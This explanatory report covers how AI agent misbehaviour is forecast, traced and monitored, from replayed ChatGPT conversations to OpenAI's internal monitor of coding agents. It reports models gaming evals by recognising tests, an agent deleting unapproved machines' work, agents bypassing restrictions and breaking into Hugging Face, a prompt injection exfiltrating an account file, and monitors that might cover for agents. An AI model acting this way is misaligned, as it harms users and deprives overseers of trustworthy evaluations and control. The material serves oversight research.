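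Williams and colleagues report that they registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse.

Williams and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If the simulation were perfect, the replayed and real rates would differ only by chance. The gap between the two rates explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's would have put the forecasts off by a factor of only about 2.5 at worst. They suspect the main cause of the gap was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this, so later forecasts may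 be better.

Real use also changes while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the model during those weeks. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

The audit in step 3 had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated release of that model would have revealed the behavior beforehand. But the behavior was fairly common, and they ran the audit in retrospect. They also forecast it less accurately than any other behavior for GPT-5.4, so the method may discover a problem and still measure it badly.

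### Models that recognize a test

An eval can be misleading if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of some alignment evals, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored.

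Williams and colleagues looked for both in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, and had a monitor read the original model's reasoning for metagaming:

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME (maths competition questions) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
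| SWE-bench (bug fixes) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. The shop's test suite would be just as easy to spot, since its order database contains only a mug and a kettle. Replay starts with real use, so it looks almost the same.

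Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, as the AIME row shows, and thinking about it doesn't always change the result. The problem is worst for evals of honesty and rule-following, because a model that recognizes one can behave well just for the test, whereas it still has to solve the problems in a maths test. The metagaming figures may also be too low, because they count only what the model writes in its reasoning.

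OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of evals, especially on impossible coding tasks, but it found very little in replayed conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment evals doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Replay is much harder for agents because their next step often depends on the state of other systems. Suppose the shop replays last month's complaint about the kettle. The old agent looked up the mug by mistake, so the recording has no result to return if the new agent correctly looks up the kettle. The shop could query the real database, but a person may have refunded the kettle since then. If the shop let the new agent use the real payment system, the agent might pay customers a second time.

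Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated tool call could return the original result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
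- read-only access to network services

To test realism, another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, about the rate expected from guessing. But a simulated result, such as the price of the kettle, can look real and still be wrong.

OpenAI has kept using the method for its coding agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge mistook the simulated run for a real one 42% of the time. The simulation suggested that this model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real sessions. In one of those sessions, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three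 others and deleted work from them.

This is the best evidence so far that replay can predict how an agent will behave, though some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself. OpenAI also notes that its staff use the agent differently from customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol received.

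### Rare failures and public data

Replay can find a failure only if the sample includes a conversation that triggers it. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A smaller company has fewer conversations to replay, so it can measure only much more common failures. If the shop replays a month of conversations at 500 a day, a failure that happens once in 50,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of appearing.

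Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting the rates to account for this. That wouldn't help with failures that no old conversation can trigger. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses, last month's customers won't have asked for it, so the shop would need simulated users or hand-written tasks to test it.

People outside the big AI companies also have no recorded conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as misstating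 tool results, were about 37 times as large as errors for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so the data resembles little of what agents do now. A company building a support agent would learn more from a few thousand of its own conversations.

### What failures and forecasts can prove

The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic show that an agent or model can pass a serious set of checks and still get worse for users. In these cases, nobody measured the thing that went wrong, the tests never reached the state that triggered it, the evals were too small, or the fault began later. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because companies rarely report on releases that went as expected. The same evals may have stopped many bad changes that nobody outside the company heard about, so a team that read only these reports could wrongly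 conclude that evals are nearly useless.

The forecasting study is better evidence because Williams and colleagues chose what to measure in advance and reported their misses as well as their hits. It suggests that tests based on real conversations often predict large changes in behavior but are less reliable for small ones. However, it mostly covers single replies in ChatGPT. The same LLM judges graded both the forecasts and the real conversations, so if a judge systematically missed some kind of lie, the forecast and observed rates could match perfectly and both be too low. The study also doesn't test whether an agent that passes more of a team's tasks will solve more problems for the team's customers.

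Replay wouldn't have prevented all the failures either. It would have produced plenty of sycophantic replies from the new GPT-4o, but OpenAI would still have needed a grader or an auditor that marked them as faults. It probably wouldn't have exposed the bug in Claude Code unless Anthropic replayed whole sessions through the real harness, including the hour of idle time. No replay before release could have revealed the later routing fault.

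A team can measure how well its tests predict real use by using the last step of OpenAI's method. Before each release, the shop could write down the rates it expects, such as false confirmations falling from 1% of refunds to 0.5%, then check a random sample of real refunds a month later. After ten releases, it would have a record of when its evals were right, including the releases where nothing went wrong.

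## Whether recorded runs can explain why an agent failed

When the shop checks a random sample of its refunds, it will sometimes find one that should not have been made. An engineer then has to work out why the agent issued it, starting with the trace. A good trace often shows where a run went wrong, but proving the cause takes more work. Language models still struggle to find the faulty step in a long trace.

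### How a trace is put together

Programmers developed tracing before agents existed, to find which of the dozens of services behind a website was making a page slow. Each span, or recorded step, has a name, a start time, an end time, a status (success or error) and any number of labelled values called attributes. It also has its own identifier, its trace's identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The parent identifiers link the spans into a tree.

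For the refund agent, the tree's top span covers everything the agent does in response to one customer message. Its child spans are the model calls and tool calls. A tool call can have children too, such as a request to the payment system.

A conversation often produces several traces because each customer message starts a new run, so the harness gives those traces the same session identifier. If the agent looked up the wrong order on Monday and refunded it on Tuesday, an engineer needs both traces to see what happened.

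The payment system runs on a different computer and has no way of knowing which trace its work belongs to. The harness solves this by adding a line to its request:

```text
traceparent: 00-7d3e91c40ab25f6688e1d2c7b9043fa5-52c8e07b1f9a6d34-01
```

The longest number identifies the trace, and the next one identifies the span that made the request. The payment system copies the trace identifier into its own spans and records the harness's span as their parent. The identifiers can be passed the same way when one agent hands work to another. But if any service along the route drops this line, its spans start a new trace, and the engineer finds two unconnected fragments.

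*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems usually record individual model and tool calls well, but record less consistently how agents and services interact.

### The trace of a wrong refund

Suppose the shop has moved its returns policy out of the agent's prompt and into a library of documents that the agent searches. In June, the shop cut the return period for unwanted items from 60 days to 30. In November, a customer asks to return a $60 lamp that arrived 45 days ago, and the agent refunds it. The trace looks like this, with times in seconds and the tokens that went into and came out of each model call:

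```text
invoke_agent refund-agent        0.0–7.4   11,550 in, 245 out   OK
  chat (model call 1)            0.0–1.1    1,850 in,  40 out   OK
  execute_tool verify_identity   1.1–1.3                        OK
  chat (model call 2)            1.3–2.3    1,950 in,  40 out   OK
  execute_tool get_order         2.3–2.5                        OK
  chat (model call 3)            2.5–3.6    2,110 in,  45 out   OK
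  execute_tool search_policy     3.6–4.0                        OK
    GET /policies                3.7–3.9                        OK
  chat (model call 4)            4.0–5.3    2,775 in,  50 out   OK
  execute_tool issue_refund      5.3–5.9                        OK
    POST /refunds                5.4–5.8                        OK
  chat (model call 5)            5.9–7.4    2,865 in,  70 out   OK
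```

The engineer works backwards from the refund. The payment system paid the amount that the model requested in call 4, so the payment code is fine. The model had just read the result of `search_policy`, and the engineer opens that span:

```text
query:     return period for unwanted items
document:  returns-policy, version 3
result:    "Customers may return unwanted items within 60 days."
```

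Version 3 is the old policy. The model applied it correctly, so rewriting the prompt would be a waste of time. The engineer should remove version 3 from the library and look for other refunds that relied on it. The trace doesn't show why the old version was still there, because that mistake happened months before the run, but the library's change history might.

As with the refund for the wrong order, ordinary monitoring would not raise an alarm. All 12 spans succeeded, 7.4 seconds is a normal time for this agent, and the policy service returned a document that matched the search. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, likewise found that failed runs often finish without a clear error signal.

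### Shared names for spans

If every observability tool used its own names for spans and attributes, a team that changed tools would have to rebuild all its charts and searches. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does, publishes shared names called semantic conventions. Its conventions for generative AI include a span for each part of the agent loop:

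| Span | What it covers | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | `invoke_agent refund-agent` |
| `chat` | One call to a chat model | `chat gpt-4` |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | `execute_tool issue_refund` |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names a model call after the operation and the requested model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the main attributes of an agent run. A tracing tool must record the operation and the model's provider, and should record the agent's name and version and the conversation identifier when it has them. OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts, and the model that responded as well as the model requested. The two models can differ, for example when a provider points a general name like `gpt-4` to a dated version.

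Recording the text of messages is "Opt-In", so a team has to turn it on. OpenObserve, which makes observability software, explains that prompts and responses routinely contain personal data. But without the text, the trace of the lamp refund would show only that a policy search took 0.4 seconds and succeeded. The engineer could not find the fault from the trace unless the team had added the document's version as a custom attribute.

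The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", so names can still change. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every recent version, including one that replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A chart that relied on the old name would go blank after the switch, so OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep sending the old names until a team chooses the new ones.

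In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the new repository had no official release as of August 21. OpenTelemetry's old page, *Moved*, now only links to the new location, so teams should check whether the guides they follow use outdated names.

OpenInference is an older set of conventions from Arize. It also builds on OpenTelemetry, so the same software can carry both kinds of trace, but many of the names differ. For instance, OpenInference stores the model's name in `llm.model_name`, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.request.model`. Translating the names is easy, but Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that records with the same structure don't always mean the same thing. One framework might record a model call and its retry as one span and another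 as two, so a chart comparing their call counts would be misleading.

### What a trace leaves out

Spans come from code inside the agent's program or the services it calls, so the trace omits anything that happens elsewhere. This matters most for coding agents. When an agent runs `build.sh`, the trace may contain only one successful tool call, even if the script downloaded another program and sent a password file to a stranger.

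*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent from outside its program. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core. One program reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them. Another records when the agent, or any program it started, opens a file, connects to the network or launches another program. The tool then links the two records by checking which program started which, what happened within a fraction of a second of a model's response, and whether a file name or command in the response appeared in a later action.

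In one trial, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read a system file of user accounts and send it to another server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and condensed 521 events to 37. A second language model then read those 37 events and flagged the attack with high confidence. Across three coding tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

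These results show that outside recording is practical, but Zheng, Yu and colleagues ran each task only three times in each condition and don't report a false alarm rate. Outside recording also covers only the machine it runs on. If the shop's payment company made a mistake on its own servers, AgentSight wouldn't record it.

Traces often don't show who authorized an action either. The lamp trace names the agent that issued the refund. If a second agent had asked it to, the shop would want to know whether a customer or an employee had started the chain of requests, and whether that person was allowed to approve refunds. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that few logging systems record permissions. Some do so through a shared gateway between agents and outside services, which labels each action with details of who delegated the task.

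The model's reasoning is harder to recover. Some providers hide it, so the harness can't record it. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but the result is another model's guess. Even reasoning the agent wrote down may not be what caused its action. If the model had written "the customer seems upset, so I'll approve this" before refunding the lamp, an engineer might blame the customer's tone. To find out, the engineer would have to change the tone or the policy and run the agent again.

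### Sorting failures into types

An engineer with hundreds of failed runs needs a way to group them. A common starting point is MAST, a taxonomy from UC Berkeley that divides the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. The types include failing to ask for clarification, stopping too early and approving a wrong result. When MAST's developers had three people label 15 traces independently, the labelers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

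A label from such a list describes what happened in a run, which may be unrelated to why the run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. An engineer who looked only at the failed runs might try to stop the agent from repeating steps, even though some repetition is probably a normal part of searching.

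The list also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's agents shared a workspace. Some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures occur only when agents work for different owners and hold private information.

Finding rare types of failure takes far more traces than finding common ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into broad categories and 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category and about 81% of the detailed types on average. Reaching 99% took 2,000 runs. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest types, so a team that reads 50 traces by hand could easily miss it.

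### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Finding the fault in the lamp trace took a few minutes because the trace had only 12 spans. Longer traces can take far more work, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. They first need to define the faulty step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Step *t* is decisive if:

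Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the lamp trace, either correcting the search result or replacing the refund request with a refusal would have prevented the refund, so the search counts because it came first. This rule is a convention, and the earliest error isn't always the best place for a repair. The shop could also have the refund tool check the delivery date, which would block late refunds whatever policy the model had read.

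Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a test called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and step. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled those by discussion. They worked from the logs and didn't rerun each task with the step corrected, so the labels used as correct answers are expert opinions about what would have happened.

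The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2%. GPT-4o named the agent more accurately when it read the whole log at once, and usually named the step more accurately when it read one step at a time. When it read the whole log, it found the right step in about 13% of the short logs, compared with 19% for random guessing.

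Newer models are much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on part of Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The GPT-4o row comes from the original study and uses the step-by-step method without the correct answer to the task:

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
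|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, and the newest may do better still. But the best model tested still picked the wrong step in about half the short logs and three fifths of the long ones. The differences between the new models mean little, because their percentages for long logs appear to come from only 28 logs. Opus 4.8's 39% would then mean it got 11 right, with a 95% interval from 24% to 58%.

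Zheng, Wu and colleagues also found signs that models can detect more than they report. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes each step. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B identified the faulty step in at most 14% of the short logs, while a probe of the same model identified it in 48%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probe was trained on labelled logs and may have picked up where faults usually occur. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a team can use one only with models it runs itself.

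A step's position in a run can be a good clue to whether the first error occurred there. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI scientists, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first tool call. A program that always picked that step would beat every model in the table without reading the runs. Any score for finding faults therefore needs to be compared with simple guesses.

### Longer traces and wrong explanations

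The hardest tests use raw traces of the kind that observability tools store. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces of research and coding agents, recorded in the OpenInference format. Experts marked 841 errors in them, nearly six per trace. Models had to locate each error and identify its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the coding traces. Many traces were too long for some models to read.

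Those models are now old, and the test requires finding every error, including harmless formatting mistakes. But finding just the key error in these traces is also hard. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave a GPT-4o judge basic details of each step in 143 of them. The judge never picked the exact step and came within two steps in 18% of the traces. Always guessing the middle step gave the right answer in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces.

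Organizing a trace before a model reads it seems to help. *CodeTracer* (2026) found that all three models it tested on coding runs located relevant steps better in a structured trace than in raw logs. About 45% of the steps that GPT-5 flagged had contributed to the failure. Claude Sonnet 4 found 55% of the relevant steps, more than GPT-5, but raised more false alarms.

A model can also find the right step but explain the failure incorrectly. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnosis tool for coding agents found the exact step in 40% to 56% of cases, depending on the model it used, and came within three steps in 62% to 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro located the fault most often but explained it correctly in only 46% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of correct explanations, at 53%. An engineer can save time by starting near the suggested step, but the explanation alone isn't reliable enough to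 base a repair on.

Models are more useful for spotting patterns across many failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods on the failures of one multi-agent system. Despite many mistakes on individual runs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which is enough for a team to know which agent to work on first.

### Testing a suspected cause

A trace records only one run, so it can't show what would have happened if the agent had received a different policy. To test that, the engineer can restore the state just before the `search_policy` call, connect a stand-in payment system, return the current policy instead of the old one, and let the agent continue.

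The engineer should also run several trials with each policy. If the agent issues the refund in 19 of 20 trials with the old policy and in none of 20 with the new one, the old policy is clearly the cause. If it issues the refund in half the trials with each policy, the engineer has probably found a real fault that didn't cause this failure.

Wang, Sun and colleagues found few studies that run this kind of test. Most infer the cause from recorded runs. One exception is DoVer, which changes a suspected message or plan and then reruns the steps that follow. Reruns are expensive, and some are impossible because the original actions can't be undone or an outside service has changed. Another method, FAMAS, compares repeated runs of the same task, without changing any step, and looks for steps that are more common in failures than in successes. This can narrow the search, but a step such as an apology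 to the customer may be common in failures because it's a reaction to the real fault.

Changing one step can also produce better tests for diagnosis tools. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives much stronger evidence of the cause than an expert's reading of a log. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures have more than one acceptable answer. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves, as the example of Mohammadi's support desk suggested.

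### The cost of keeping traces

Traces that include message text grow quickly because each model call repeats the earlier conversation. The lamp trace contains 11,550 input tokens, although the last prompt, which includes almost everything before it, has only 2,865. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then *n* model calls have a total input of:

np + a × n(n − 1) / 2

If the first prompt has 1,850 tokens and each step adds 250, the prompts for 100 calls total about 1.4 million tokens, although the final prompt has fewer than 27,000. Storing each message only once would save most of that space but make the trace harder to search. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to query.

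Storing traces would cost the shop little. At about four characters per token, 5,000 traces like the lamp refund would take up roughly 240 MB a day. The research traces in TRAIL are much longer, averaging about 287,000 tokens, or a little over 1 MB each, so 5,000 a day would take up about 6 GB a day, or 2 TB a year. Having a model read the traces costs extra. In the Who&When tests, diagnosing one long log took between 17,000 and 149,000 tokens, depending on the method.

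Many teams keep only a sample of their traces. If the shop kept a random 10%, there would be a 90% chance that the trace behind any given complaint was missing. If it kept every trace with an error and discarded most of the others, it would probably lose the trace of the lamp refund, which contained no errors. The shop could instead keep every trace in which money moved, along with a random sample of the rest.

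### Private data in traces

A support agent's traces can contain names, addresses, order histories and anything else customers mention. Traces of several agents working together may expose even more. AgentLeak, a study described by Wang, Sun and colleagues, found that private information can pass between agents even when it never appears in the final answer. A trace of those messages would store that information. AgentSight, which records from outside the program, raises the same problem because it reads decrypted messages even when the team hasn't turned on message text in its ordinary traces.

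The simplest protection is to remove personal details before saving the trace, but this can also remove evidence of the failure. Suppose the agent sent a replacement lamp to another customer's address. If the software replaced both the correct address and the wrong one with the word "address", the mistake would disappear from the trace. Replacing them with "address 1" and "address 2" would hide the details but still show that the addresses differ. The team can also limit who may read the text, and can delete it after a few weeks while keeping the times, token counts and results for longer.

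An engineer often needs very little recorded text to diagnose a failure. The version number of the returns policy would have been enough to find the fault in the lamp refund, and it contains nothing about the customer. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers withhold one kind of record at a time to see which ones a diagnosis needs. The shop could try this on old failures whose causes it knows before it decides what to stop recording.

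## What live monitoring catches, misses and costs

An engineer can diagnose a wrong refund only after somebody has noticed it. The shop's agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, far more than anyone can read, so software has to pick out the ones a person should read. Offline tests can't do this. Grafana, a monitoring software company, advises teams in *Manage test suites and experiments* to test a planned change on known cases and to keep using online evaluation to see how the agent behaves with real traffic.

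### How a live run gets its score

Nobody has written down the right answer for a live conversation, which Anthropic lists among the drawbacks of production monitoring. Teams therefore combine several weaker sources of evidence:

| Source | Conversations covered | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Code | All of them | The agent paid two refunds for one order |
| LLM judge | A sample | The agent didn't say when a person would reply |
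| Customers | Those who react | A thumbs-down, or a second complaint within a week |
| Staff | A few dozen a week | A polite refusal that the policy didn't justify |

Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* describes a three-step setup. A team first writes an evaluator, which is either a prompt for an LLM judge or a short function. It then tries the evaluator on past conversations until the verdicts look right. Finally, it adds a rule that selects new conversations by filters and a sampling rate. Langfuse shows how much traffic matched the rule in the past seven days and estimates the cost of an LLM judge, so the team can lower the sampling rate before incurring that cost.

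If one verdict costs one cent and the shop runs four judges, judging every conversation would cost $200 a day, and judging 10% would cost $20. A company with a thousand times as many customers would pay $200,000 or $20,000 a day. LangChain also uses 10% as its example of a sampling rate that controls costs. Splunk lets teams sample runs for LLM judges only, so code checks still cover every run.

The sample should consist of whole runs. If a tool picked each step separately at a 10% rate, it would pick all five model calls in the lamp refund only once in 100,000 runs, so the judge would almost always be missing at least one. Fiddler, another monitoring company, either scores every matching step in a trace or skips the whole trace, though it still stores the traces it skips.

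A team can also sample risky conversations more heavily. If 1,000 of the shop's 5,000 daily conversations end in a refund, the shop might judge all of those and 10% of the rest, or 1,400 in total. Say the judge flags 30 of the refunds and 2 of the others. Dividing 32 by 1,400 gives 2.3%, which is far too high for the agent as a whole. Each flag among the others represents ten conversations, so the right estimate is 50 flags in 5,000, or 1%.

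Customers' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, but Anthropic warns that they are sparse, come from a self-selected group and rarely explain what went wrong. Suppose 250 conversations a day go badly, and 10% of those customers press thumbs-down, along with 1% of everybody else. The shop gets about 73 thumbs-down ratings, of which only 25 are for bad conversations, and the other 225 bad conversations go unreported. A customer who receives a false confirmation may even press thumbs-up, because they won't notice the missing $40 until days later. The shop should therefore link each conversation to anything the customer writes in the following week.

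### Drift and alerts

A monitoring tool can also detect changes that no single conversation would reveal. Drift means a gradual change in what customers ask or in how the agent responds. One common measure of it, the population stability index, compares the mix of conversations in two periods:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose that in December, refund questions fall from 50% of the shop's conversations to 30%, delivery questions rise from 30% to 55%, and everything else falls from 20% to 15%. The population stability index is then 0.27, above the 0.25 commonly used as the threshold for a large shift. The agent hasn't necessarily got worse, but it has no tool for tracking deliveries, and most of the team's tests concern refunds, so its old scores are a weaker guide to how well it serves its current customers.

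An alert notifies the team when a measure crosses a limit. Setting the limit involves the same trade-off as a release gate, except that the alert gets a new chance to be wrong every day. Suppose the shop judges 500 conversations a day and normally sees 5% flagged, or 25. The table assumes a team with 20 such measures that vary independently:

| Alert when the judge flags | False alerts across 20 measures | Chance per day of catching a rise to 7% |
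|---|---|---|
| 35 or more | About four a week | 53% |
| 40 or more | About one every three weeks | 21% |

The team would wait nearly five days on average to learn of the rise with the higher limit, while with the lower one it would usually know within two days. But people who get four false alerts a week may start ignoring them. The shop could use the higher limit for daily alerts and also check the weekly average, since a small rise is much easier to see in 3,500 conversations than in 500.

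### Watching actions, and blocking them

Unlike a chatbot that only talks, which can do harm only through what it tells people, an agent can do harm before it has told anyone anything. For example, a coding agent may delete a colleague's files in the first ten minutes of a job that lasts hours, then leave this out of its closing summary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) therefore defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. The institute wants monitoring to catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorized actions, and to trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

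A monitor can check an action after the agent has taken it or block the action until the check finishes. Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, and it works well when the shop can reverse a mistake, such as a ticket in the wrong queue. Blocking suits actions like payments and deletions. The price check in the refund tool is a blocking check that takes little compute because it needs no model.

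Using a language model to block actions causes more delay and more false stops. The lamp refund took 7.4 seconds and four tool calls. If a model needs one second to approve each call, the customer waits 11.4 seconds. If the model stops 0.5% of good calls, about 2% of four-call conversations will hit a false stop, or roughly 100 a day at the shop. Checking only the 1,000 refunds would cause about 5 false stops a day and add one second to each of those conversations. A support manager could easily review 5 held refunds a day, but probably not 100 held calls.

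### The arithmetic of rare failures

Random sampling measures common faults well but often misses rare ones. If one run in 10,000 is bad, the shop would have one such conversation every two days, and a judge that scores 10% of the traffic would receive one about every 20 days. A sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including a bad one (1 − 0.9999^1000), and a team would have to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

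Checking every run solves that problem and creates another. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones:

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Good | 999,900 | About 5,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real, even though the monitor would look excellent on a balanced test set. A person would need about 424 hours to read them all at five minutes each. The monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 in 100,000 good runs if half the alerts were to be real.

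Teams can reduce this work with a second, more careful check of the flagged runs. If it also catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags only 2% of the good ones, it passes on 81 real alerts and 100 false ones, which a person can read in about 15 hours. But it misses nine failures that the first check caught, and it requires a second round of model calls. These figures also depend on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. Two models that misread the same kind of command will raise the same false alarms, so the second check may remove far fewer of them than calculated here.

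### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has tried monitoring on a very large scale with the coding agents its staff use. When it described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI was working to include the rest, mostly unusual or local setups. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

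Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that is one in 20,000, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would most likely have contained none. In most of the problems OpenAI found, the agents were too eager to get around restrictions while trying to finish the user's task. OpenAI reported no evidence of agents pursuing goals of their own.

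The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had reported. The employees' reports are a useful check because they didn't depend on the monitor, but they cover only the kinds of failure that employees notice. Even for those failures, if employees had reported 10 cases, catching all 10 would still be compatible with a true recall of 72%. Nobody can calculate the monitor's recall for all failures from these reports, because nobody knows how many failures both the employees and the monitor missed.

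The absence of top-level alerts has the same limitation. If the monitor catches 90% of the worst failures, the chance that it misses two in a row is only 1%. But if it catches only 1% of the failures that an agent has hidden well, the chance that it misses 300 in a row is still 5%.

When the monitor and the agent are built on the same model, there is another reason to doubt the monitor, since both may have the same blind spots, or the monitor might cover for the agent. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each run, including older models. A more direct test is to insert runs with known, well-hidden faults and count how many the monitor catches, as Mohammadi did on the simulated support desk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and the company plans to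 let independent evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

### The incident of July 2026

A monitor can't catch problems in runs it doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), but the system wasn't running on those agents.

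OpenAI's claim is plausible but hard to check. The company made it after learning what to look for. An alert more than a day ahead would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The outside investigation didn't test the claim, because its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is still the most detailed study of what can be learned from agents' records. It describes six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a shared storage area that the agents had turned into a message board.

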